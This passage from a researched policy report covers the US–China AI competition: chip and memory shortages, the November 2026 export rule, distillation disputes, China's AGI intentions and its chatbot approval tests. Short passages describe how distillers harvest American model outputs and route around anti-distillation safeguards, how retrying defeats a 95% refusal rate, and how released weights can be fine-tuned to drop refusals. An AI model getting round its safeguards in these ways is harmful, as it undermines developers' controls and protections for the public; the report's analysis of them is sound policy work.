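Memory is also scarce. An AI chip needs very fast memory beside the processor, or the processor sits idle waiting for data. China can't produce enough of this memory, and the US has banned its sale to China since December 2024. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16% of the AI chips Huawei made in 2026 used Chinese memory, and the rest depended on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

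Training adds another difficulty because it spreads one model over thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. Huawei's own network for this has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. More chips can make up for weaker ones only up to a point. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) calculates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which would use more energy and make the work harder to divide.

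Software also holds Chinese developers back. They have written most of their low-level AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and have to rewrite and retune it for Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek was doing this in late November. Still, Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to power training. Running a finished model generally puts less load on the links between chips than training does, so it makes sense that Chinese hardware has made more progress with running models.

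### The November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department's new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre gives, or will give, a company from China or another restricted country access to a large amount of compute. It does not ban renting. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s.

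For a frontier developer, 750 chips is very little. The hypothetical training run in the first section, which took 35 days on 10,000 chips, would take about 15 months on 750.

BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres that share resources or workloads, so splitting an order between several sites does not avoid the rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers customers who train or provide models for a Chinese company, so ordering through an intermediary does not avoid it either. The rule can apply to chips already installed if a data centre starts using them for a large Chinese customer. Suppliers must keep records of who owns the data centre's customers, and if the data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

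Operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will review applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so some arrangements may survive. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems of the kind online shops and social media companies use, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) points out.

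To curb smuggling, a separate part of the rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain pre-approved organisations.

Six months before the rule, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) set out a case for leaving rentals alone. It said that renting let Washington see what Chinese technology companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud services, and left Washington the option of restricting access later. The rule gives up part of each benefit to reduce China's access to compute.

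As a rough estimate based on IFP's conversion, China would fall about six weeks further behind if it lost every rented chip and these were a quarter of its compute, or about two months if they were a third. These are averages, and some developers depend on foreign data centres far more than others.

### Money, people, data and electricity

The difference in money is at least as large as the difference in chips. American companies attracted $285.9 billion of private AI investment, against $12.4 billion for Chinese ones, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These figures overstate the difference in total funding because they leave out state money. Still, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than MiniMax and Z.ai combined. China's six leading AI companies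 together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, so they cannot easily match American spending from revenue.

China is much stronger in talent. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the main AI conference. Many of them work in America and stay there. Qian cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at US institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at one in 2025. Pay at leading Chinese developers is about an eighth of the American level, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. But China no longer needs returning emigrants to build a strong model. More than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's R1 had never left China to study or work, according to a Stanford analysis in Time. A shortage of chips probably holds Chinese developers back more than a shortage of talent, since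 researchers without compute can't test their ideas.

Most of the data that the Chinese state and big platforms collect is of little use for frontier models, though people often count it as a Chinese advantage. Developers in both countries pretrain on largely the same internet text, of which only about 1.1% is in Chinese, and Chinese platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers. The scarce data is now for post-training. It consists of hard tasks, automatic checks of the answers, and simulated workplaces, called environments, where a model can practise. Qian reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis projected that post-training would take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024.

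American companies supply much of this training material and also sell it to Chinese developers. Interconnects suggests that Chinese developers may be buying many of the same environments as their American rivals and releasing the resulting models sooner, though it has little firm evidence of how much they buy. ChinaTalk argues that waiting also saves money, because environments and datasets get far cheaper within months.

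China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Cheap power makes it easier to run less efficient chips, such as three Ascends in place of one Nvidia chip, but it doesn't ease the shortage of chips and memory.

### Efficient models and the 6-million-dollar claim

Chinese developers have put much of their ingenuity into getting more from each chip. The main example is the mixture-of-experts design, in which DeepSeek-V3, the base model behind R1, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Each token therefore takes about an eighteenth of the arithmetic that a conventional model of that size would need, although all 671 billion parameters still have to fit in memory.

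DeepSeek also reduced the memory needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each new token to the earlier ones. To avoid repeating calculations, the program stores a set of numbers for every earlier token in each layer of the model, and with long documents these can fill the chip's memory. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, stores one compressed list per token in each layer and expands it when needed. V3 keeps 576 numbers per token in each layer, where the standard method with the same design would keep 32,768. This saving is especially valuable in China, which is short of memory chips. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites multi-head latent attention as an example of efficiency research in which Chinese developers lead the world.

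The claim that DeepSeek built its model for $6 million comes from the company's technical report on V3. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million hours of chip time and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which makes $5.576 million. This figure covers the final training run of V3. DeepSeek says in the report that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries, the price of buying the chips, and the later training that turned V3 into R1.

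The $6 million figure is believable for one run. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb from the first section gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Pretraining took 2.664 million of the chip-hours, or about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, which is realistic for the H800s that DeepSeek used. But developing such a model from scratch would cost another company more than $6 million.

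Efficiency alone can't close the gap, partly because DeepSeek and others publish their methods, which American developers can use on many more chips. ChinaTalk also cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect developers with less compute to discover better methods faster, since finding them takes experiments that need compute. According to Interconnects, though, Z.ai is probably far more compute-efficient than OpenAI or Anthropic. Both claims could be true if Chinese developers use known methods more carefully while American developers discover more new methods.

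### How distillation works

In ordinary distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of its own larger one, which is uncontroversial. The dispute is about Chinese developers who collect outputs from American models, whose terms of service restrict using those outputs to train competing models.

The developer first writes a large number of prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, and sends them to the stronger model, the "teacher". It records the answers and, if it can get them, the reasoning that led to them. Next it throws out bad answers, for instance by running each program to see if it works. Then it trains its own model, the "student", to predict the teacher's answers one token at a time. For a prompt *x* and an answer with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training reduces

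−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The sum falls as the student comes to find the teacher's answer more likely.

Distillation takes less compute than reinforcement learning because the student model gets a correction at every token. In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of tokens and learn only that the result was wrong. In an example from Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, a small DeepSeek model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that distilling from a foreign service also saves compute because the teacher model runs on American chips. Once one Chinese developer has done this, others can distil from its model.

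The student gets examples of the teacher's outputs, but not its weights, its training environments or the systems that ran its training. Interconnects stresses that nobody can distil those systems, which a developer needs to go beyond the teacher. The student also can't copy behaviour that the teacher doesn't show. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this explains K3's weakness in cyberattacks: if Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs, the data would have contained few advanced attacks, because Anthropic blocks requests for them. That fits the results, but K3 might also be weak at hacking because Moonshot spent little effort on it.

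OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning as well. This leaves little except the answer to a mathematics problem, but it hides less of the work in programming, because the developer's own computer carries out many of the model's actions, such as editing files and running tests, and can record them. Chinese developers can train on those actions and check the resulting code themselves. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

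### The dispute over distillation

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. In February 2026 it reported over 16 million suspect interactions through more than 24,000 accounts, which it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Toner's (2026) testimony to a US Senate committee. In September it put the number at nearly 200 million and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among those responsible. Alibaba's campaign made up 151 million of these and targeted software engineering and long tasks.

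These are Anthropic's own figures. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a think-tank report critical of the practice, cautions that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's earlier counts. Counting exchanges may also overstate the number of useful training examples, since an agent can need many exchanges to finish one task. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has argued for tighter controls on them.

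There is independent evidence that the practice is common, though at a much smaller scale. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into industry. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba's researchers described a more systematic version in 2025. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through industry, but contain no instruction for companies to copy American models.

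The US government took up the complaint. At meetings in Chengdu in July, Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some of this activity could amount to intellectual property theft. In September, after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

Chinese officials in Chengdu defended distillation as a standard technique. They were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft, but promised nothing specific. In September the Chinese government publicly rejected the accusations and threatened "countermeasures" if Washington used them to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and credits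 its own changes to the model's architecture. The practice goes in both directions. Thinking Machines, an American company, reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

Estimates of how much distillation helps differ widely. IFP thinks it makes up about 6.5 of the 13 months by which China's shortage of compute should set it back, which IFP equates to having four times as many chips. It based this partly on DeepSeek's experiments with small student models, which may be a poor guide to a model the size of K3. Interconnects doubts that distillation is the main factor and gives more weight to skilled teams, more post-training and faster release. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters much the same.

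In July, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not distil from other companies' models, because doing so would make it hard ever to overtake them. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. This suggests that distillation matters a good deal, at least for a company that could otherwise use it, but one executive's account isn't enough to estimate how many months it saves.

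American developers have become better at preventing distillation. Anthropic says early evidence shows its safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though they may cost it 5–7% of its revenue. It also expects distillers to find ways around them. Chinese resellers already offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. If IFP is even roughly right, permanently ending distillation would set China back more than the rule on rented compute.

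### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

The first signs that these measures were slowing Chinese developers came in late November 2026, in a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but didn't. One source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. The new rule had only just taken effect, so it is unlikely to have caused the original delay, but the source said it could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5. The company claims a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters.

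Moonshot is more exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers foreign providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would normally be due in January 2027. A source said Moonshot expects the gap between releases to grow to a year or more if it loses all its foreign compute, and put K4 at around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. It has also begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to use for this.

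The evidence so far is thin. GLM-5.5 has missed one deadline, and distillation safeguards were only part of the reason. The date for K4 assumes that Moonshot gets no licences and finds no replacement.

### Do export controls work?

Chris McGuire argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that export controls hold China back. DeepSeek needed more than a year to produce its first new architecture after R1, and by its own account the result was still three to six months behind. Another view is that the controls push China to become independent sooner. CSET's *DeepSeek's Release of an Open-Weight Frontier AI Model* argues that limited compute probably prompted some of DeepSeek's innovations, and Kyle Chan's testimony to Congress describes an aggressive Chinese effort to make nearly everything in the chip industry at home. Nvidia's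 Jensen Huang, whose company would benefit from sales to China, has long argued that such sales would keep Chinese developers on American technology.

The second reading implies that Beijing would put less effort into its own chips if Washington sold China more. The best available test is the US offer to sell the H200, and the result counts against this reading. The Chinese government told companies to wait, in order to protect domestic chipmakers. The Institute for Progress expects Beijing to maintain demand for Chinese chips whatever Washington does, in which case American sales would add to China's compute without displacing Huawei's chips. A defender of the second reading could reply that Beijing wants independence because it learned from earlier controls not to rely on American suppliers. That may be true, but relaxing the controls now would not undo that lesson.

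The first reading fits the numbers better through at least 2027. Chinese substitutes are improving, but Nvidia's output is growing faster, and the controls on chipmaking tools and memory also slow the substitutes. After 2027, much depends on whether China learns to make the tools and memory itself.

The controls may also have a larger effect than the gap between the best models suggests. According to RAND's analysis, a country with ten times the compute can run ten times as many AI workers. Two countries with equally good models could therefore get very different amounts of work out of them.

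## Is China trying to build human-level AI first, or to use AI widely?

With few advanced chips, China has to choose what to use them for. The central government has mostly chosen to spread AI through the economy. It has set targets for using AI but none for reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it mentions only briefly in its current five-year plan. Some Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, and DeepSeek's founder has told investors that it comes before profit. Nobody has produced good evidence that the state is rushing to build AGI, but that alone doesn't show how Chinese developers would respond if American ones slowed down.

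### What the government has asked for

The main policy is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The government wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030.

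The devices counted in these targets include AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots, home appliances and wearables, so the percentages are not shares of the economy. China could get a long way towards 90% as people replace their old phones, even if factories worked no differently.

Under AI Plus, China also promises to support research on new model architectures and very large computing clusters. The South China Morning Post noted that the policy stops short of pursuing AGI, but saw its emphasis on foundational capabilities as a sign of wider ambitions. A later manufacturing policy, translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, is more practical and directs officials to select 1,000 companies as benchmarks for the rest of industry.

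On 12 March 2026, China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. In EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government promises to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". The plan mentions AGI in only half a sentence, on "actively exploring pathways towards general AI".

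Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, literally means "general-purpose AI", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that matches human intelligence. But it is also the usual Chinese term for AGI, and the state news agency Xinhua used "artificial general intelligence" in its English report *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). The wording alone doesn't show which meaning officials intended.

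Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, points out that the government's annual work report, submitted at the same session, doesn't mention AGI. She concludes that officials consider it worth researching but not urgent. However, in the plan's entry on brain science, the government promises to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system", and "build" is a stronger word than "explore". That entry is separate from the one on AI, so the state seems to be backing at least one route to general intelligence that doesn't depend on large language models.

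Readers of the plan disagree about its tone. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls it "remarkably subdued" on AI. Chorzempa finds military metaphors and talk of fierce international competition in it, much like the language of the White House's AI Action Plan. According to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the government pledges "extraordinary measures" to become a global leader in AI and other technologies. These descriptions are compatible if Beijing mostly wants industrial leadership. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* interprets the plan this way, saying it puts practical use across the economy ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier.

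### Where public money goes

Most known government support in China makes AI cheaper to buy and run, especially on Chinese chips. Charles Sun of Yale writes in the DigiChina forum that the finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20% cheaper when the government compares bids, and that electricity subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Sun argues that the state makes it profitable for companies to follow its priorities rather than telling them which models to build. Z.ai, for example, adapted its models to Huawei's chips because public-sector customers in effect require this.

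State-influenced lending is much larger, but it covers all kinds of technology, so it is weak evidence of whether China is prioritizing AGI. Small and medium-sized technology companies owed 3.63 trillion yuan, or over $500 billion, at the end of 2025. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society reports that some big banks aim to increase loans to innovative companies by about 30%.

The state also invests directly in model developers. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund has $8.8 billion, according to Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026). At one point, the fund planned to lead DeepSeek's first outside funding round. It ended up contributing about $150 million of the more than $7.4 billion raised, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint, *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*.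 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about $3 billion himself.

The fund bought about 0.3% of DeepSeek, which was valued at over $50 billion. Unlike the other outside investors, the fund has voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). Its stake is too small to outvote Liang, who held nearly 90% before the round, but a Chinese company has other reasons to listen to its government.

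In October, DeepSeek raised far more. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* lists some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors, while *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026) puts the total at $15 billion and names Tencent and the battery maker CATL. If state institutions supplied much of the money, this would be the clearest case so far of public money funding a company that says it is pursuing AGI.

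### Companies that want AGI

Liang told investors that DeepSeek would put long-term work on AGI ahead of maximising profit, according to a meeting transcript obtained by the state-owned outlet Yicai and summarised in Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. He said the company would probably keep its most advanced models open. He described compute as the biggest constraint and said that China lacked resources more than technical knowledge. DeepSeek plans to build large computing clusters of its own.

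Liang has unusual freedom to act on this. Most of the outside investors in the first round put their money into a partnership that he manages, and they can't sell for five years. Still, Mint reports that some of them have pressed him to find more ways to charge users, and DeepSeek is expanding its teams for AI agents, which could bring in revenue.

The chief executives of Alibaba and Z.ai have also said they want to pursue AGI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article discounts such statements because Chinese companies invest so much less than American ones. It compares the roughly $2 billion Z.ai had raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. But DeepSeek's October round was larger than Microsoft's total investment. Low spending is also weak evidence of low ambition, because companies that can't get enough chips will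 spend less on training however ambitious they are.

Chinese researchers also disagree about what AGI requires. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that making language models larger will produce it. He and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, think an AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Someone who believes this might pursue AGI by working on robots instead of larger chatbots, and to outsiders that work could look like ordinary industrial policy.

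### The argument that China is not racing

The view that the race story began as a Western fiction comes from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk. In his 2025 paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction", quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he adds that many people who promote the story benefit from the investment and looser regulation it brings.

In an article for The Wire China, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke base the case on what Chinese officials believe and do. They write that most of the government's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close, and see today's methods as a promising but probably inadequate step towards it. At the time, China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of major investment in anything like the Manhattan Project. The new five-year plan, which came out after the article,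 includes half a sentence about exploring AGI, but that doesn't overturn their argument.

American companies have used the idea of an AI race with China for their own ends. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that OpenAI would need billions from the government to compete. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2024, a campaign paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would give China the lead in AI. The companies' self-interest doesn't show that the race is false, since companies can profit from a real threat too.

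Some of the sources for this view also overlap. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the paper on which much of Transformer's article is based. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him to support its conclusion that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

A Chinese expert at a meeting in Tokyo said that AGI interests some people in China but drives neither Party policy nor the decisions of private and local investors, according to Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*. The government's behaviour is stronger evidence that AGI isn't driving Party policy. If the government expected AGI within two years and thought the winner would dominate the world, it would probably have bought every chip it could. Instead, it told companies to hold off on Nvidia's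 H200.

### The argument that intent is a poor guide

Another view is that China's present intentions matter much less than what it could do if it changed its mind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues, in a passage quoted by Qian, that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that don't slow down "will pull ahead". His argument requires only that Chinese developers keep going, whether or not Beijing is racing. JPMorganChase assumes in a report that China will develop technology comparable to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong hacking skills. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the Communist Party would come to recognize the importance of AGI, as Transformer recounts.

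The argument depends on two claims, that following is easier than leading and that the Chinese state could concentrate the country's resources if it chose to. The first is well supported, because Chinese developers have stayed within about half a year of the leaders with far less compute. It is harder to say how much a determined state could add. By the estimate cited in the previous section, OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry, so if Beijing gave every chip in the country to one project, that project would roughly match what OpenAI has now. It would have far more compute than any Chinese developer has today, but diverting every chip would also shut down the services that AI Plus is meant to spread.

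Many of the chips are also spread over hundreds of sites, which makes them hard to combine into one training run. Many agencies and state-owned companies run their own small data centres. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that only about 28% of Chinese organisations' computing is in the cloud, compared with about 60% in the United States. The government is now building a national network to send work to underused data centres, and plans to study the feasibility of very large clusters. Both make sense as ways to save scarce compute, but they would also make it easier to switch to a national AGI project later.

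The view that China isn't racing better describes the government's current priorities. That doesn't refute Amodei's argument, which is about what would happen during a long American slowdown. Using his argument to justify speeding up would require showing that Chinese companies could keep improving without newer American models to learn from.

### What evidence would settle it?

Another strong Chinese model a few months behind the best American one would be weak evidence of which goal China is pursuing, because people on both sides of the debate expect one. Speeches by founders don't settle the question either.

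Decisions about chips would be far more informative. A sprint would probably require the government to move compute from ordinary services to one or two developers, or to build one of the very large clusters and reserve it for training a frontier model. Buying as many Nvidia chips as possible, even if that hurt Huawei, would also suggest a sprint. A large increase in state funding for training runs would too, if it came with instructions to pursue AGI.

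Secrecy is another possible sign of a sprint to human-level AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that China and the United States don't yet show the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. An order to stop publishing the best models' weights would be a move toward such secrecy. But a company might also close its models just to earn more, and Chorzempa notes that the five-year plan leaves companies free to do so. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. That fits a sprint and an ordinary worry about losing people or trade secrets equally well.

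The claim that following is easy can also be tested. If Chinese developers fall steadily further behind as they lose access to rented chips and American models' outputs, then following depends more on American technology than the argument assumes.

### Why trailing models still matter

Many customers don't need the best model. After a permanent 75% discount, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 11 times cheaper than GPT-5.5 for input text and about 35 times cheaper for output text, according to The Decoder. Part of the saving comes from engineering. DeepSeek's figures, reported by Tech Times, show that when V4 Pro handles a million tokens, it uses 27% as much compute per token as its predecessor and 10% as much memory to store earlier tokens.

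Open weights add to the appeal, especially abroad, because neither Beijing nor the developer can switch off a copy running on a foreign customer's own machines. Open release also suits a country short of chips, because users who run the model themselves supply the compute. The government encourages open release, and in AI Plus the State Council wants universities to count open-source contributions towards students' degrees. It also presents AI as a public good to share with developing countries.

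Cheap models can spread quickly. Within a year of Xiaomi releasing its first MiMo model, the series accounted for nearly a fifth of all the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose between models, according to Gul. Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, and it was in OpenRouter's top three by the end of the month. Meituan trained it entirely on Chinese chips, which shows that domestic hardware can be used to train a popular model, though not that it can be used to train the best one.

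OpenRouter's data probably overstates Chinese developers' share of the whole market. Its users can switch models easily, so price matters a lot to them, and the data excludes customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Downloads of open-weight models are an even rougher measure, since one download may serve a single experiment or a product with a million users. ByteDance's Doubao has hundreds of millions of users, but that is weak evidence of its quality, because most people don't check benchmarks before choosing a chatbot.

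Heavy use doesn't bring in much money at these prices, which helps explain why China's leading AI companies earn much less than OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek would have to sell about 35 times as much output as OpenAI to earn the same amount.

Having the newest model matters even less in factories and public services. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China may already be years ahead at deploying AI in manufacturing, ports, power grids and hospitals. Surveys of AI use are too inconsistent to confirm this, but some industries are easier to compare. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, counts more than 20 Chinese cities with robotaxis, while American regulators have allowed commercial services in only six. She credits Chinese regulators for opening test zones and rewriting liability and insurance rules early.

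Qian warns against treating such successes as evidence that China is about to win the race to build better models. Wide use can help a developer indirectly, through revenue and data on how people use its models. But the developer can't spend that revenue on chips that nobody is allowed to sell it, and a robotaxi company's driving data won't do much to improve a language model.

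## What does Chinese law require of AI developers, and how does it compare with Western law?

The Chinese government wants AI to be widely used, and it regulates AI mainly when it is offered to the public. A company needs approval before it can launch a chatbot in China. Neither the EU nor any American state requires this. The approval test covers forbidden content, discrimination and privacy, but not weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The EU, California and New York let developers launch without permission but require the largest to assess the most serious risks. Chinese officials have written about loss of control in growing detail since 2024, though almost entirely in non-binding documents.

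### Before a chatbot can launch

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. They make the company offering a service responsible for what its model produces. The company must use lawfully obtained training data, and must remove and report illegal content. If the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register with the CAC. In practice this applies to nearly every general-purpose chatbot.

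The company applies through the CAC's office in its province. It submits its safety assessment, its terms of service, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the questions it used to test the model. Officials also test the model. If they are satisfied, the CAC adds the service to a public register. A company that only connects its app to a registered model follows a simpler local procedure.

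The measures set no pass mark. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that supporting technical documents fill in the practical requirements. The current one, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, and took effect on 1 November 2025. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), one of China's most important standards bodies for AI, is in charge of the standard. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax helped draft it.

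The standard, GB/T 45654, is recommended rather than mandatory, as the T in its number indicates. But TC260 wrote it to support registration and testing, so a company that ignores it risks being turned down.

### The question banks

The company samples each source of training data before collecting from it, and must drop any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then filters everything it has collected.

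Next, the company builds three banks of test questions. The largest has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks listed in the standard. Seventeen of these risks concern banned content or discrimination, and each needs at least 50 questions. The other 14 need at least 20 each. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company decides which risks the remaining questions cover.

Another bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The last has at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so a developer can't pass by training its model to refuse everything sensitive. The developer has to update all the banks at least once a month.

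An assessor, who may work for the company or for an outside firm it has hired, then draws samples:

| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
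| Model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | at most 5% refused |

The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, so a developer can't reach it by adding a filter. The developer must also filter content using a list of at least 10,000 keywords, update the list every week, and set rules for suspending users who repeatedly enter illegal content. After an important update to the model, the developer must assess it again.

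### What the test misses

The 31 risks fall under five headings: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, violations of people's rights such as privacy, and answers too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive uses such as medicine. The list doesn't include help with weapons or hacking, or an AI escaping control. An assessor could put a question about nerve gas under terrorism or under content that other laws prohibit, but would only check whether the model answered it badly, not how much the model could help someone determined to build a weapon.

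The pass marks would also be far too low for such risks, though a regulator might tolerate them for insults or false rumours. If a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰).

China's 2023 measures apply only to services offered to the public, so a company that uses a powerful model solely for its own research doesn't have to register it. The standard covers providers that offer a service through an app or a programming interface, and by that wording, publishing model weights is not a service. Anyone who uses those weights to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public would have to register it. Most leading Chinese developers also run their own chatbots, so some version of the model has usually passed the standard's test. But the test doesn't cover what happens when a user abroad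 downloads the weights and trains the model to stop refusing requests. Z.ai did more than the standard requires when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3.

A newer rule could reach further into companies. In April 2026, ten government bodies told universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they begin, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. (AI Safety in China is the newsletter of Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore.) Some high-risk projects need an extra round of expert review. A committee could in principle stop a dangerous training run, but much depends on standards for risk assessment and for reviewers, which official institutes had only just announced plans to develop.

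China also introduced new export controls on AI in the autumn of 2026. AI Safety in China described them in an October headline as "not the end of open weight".

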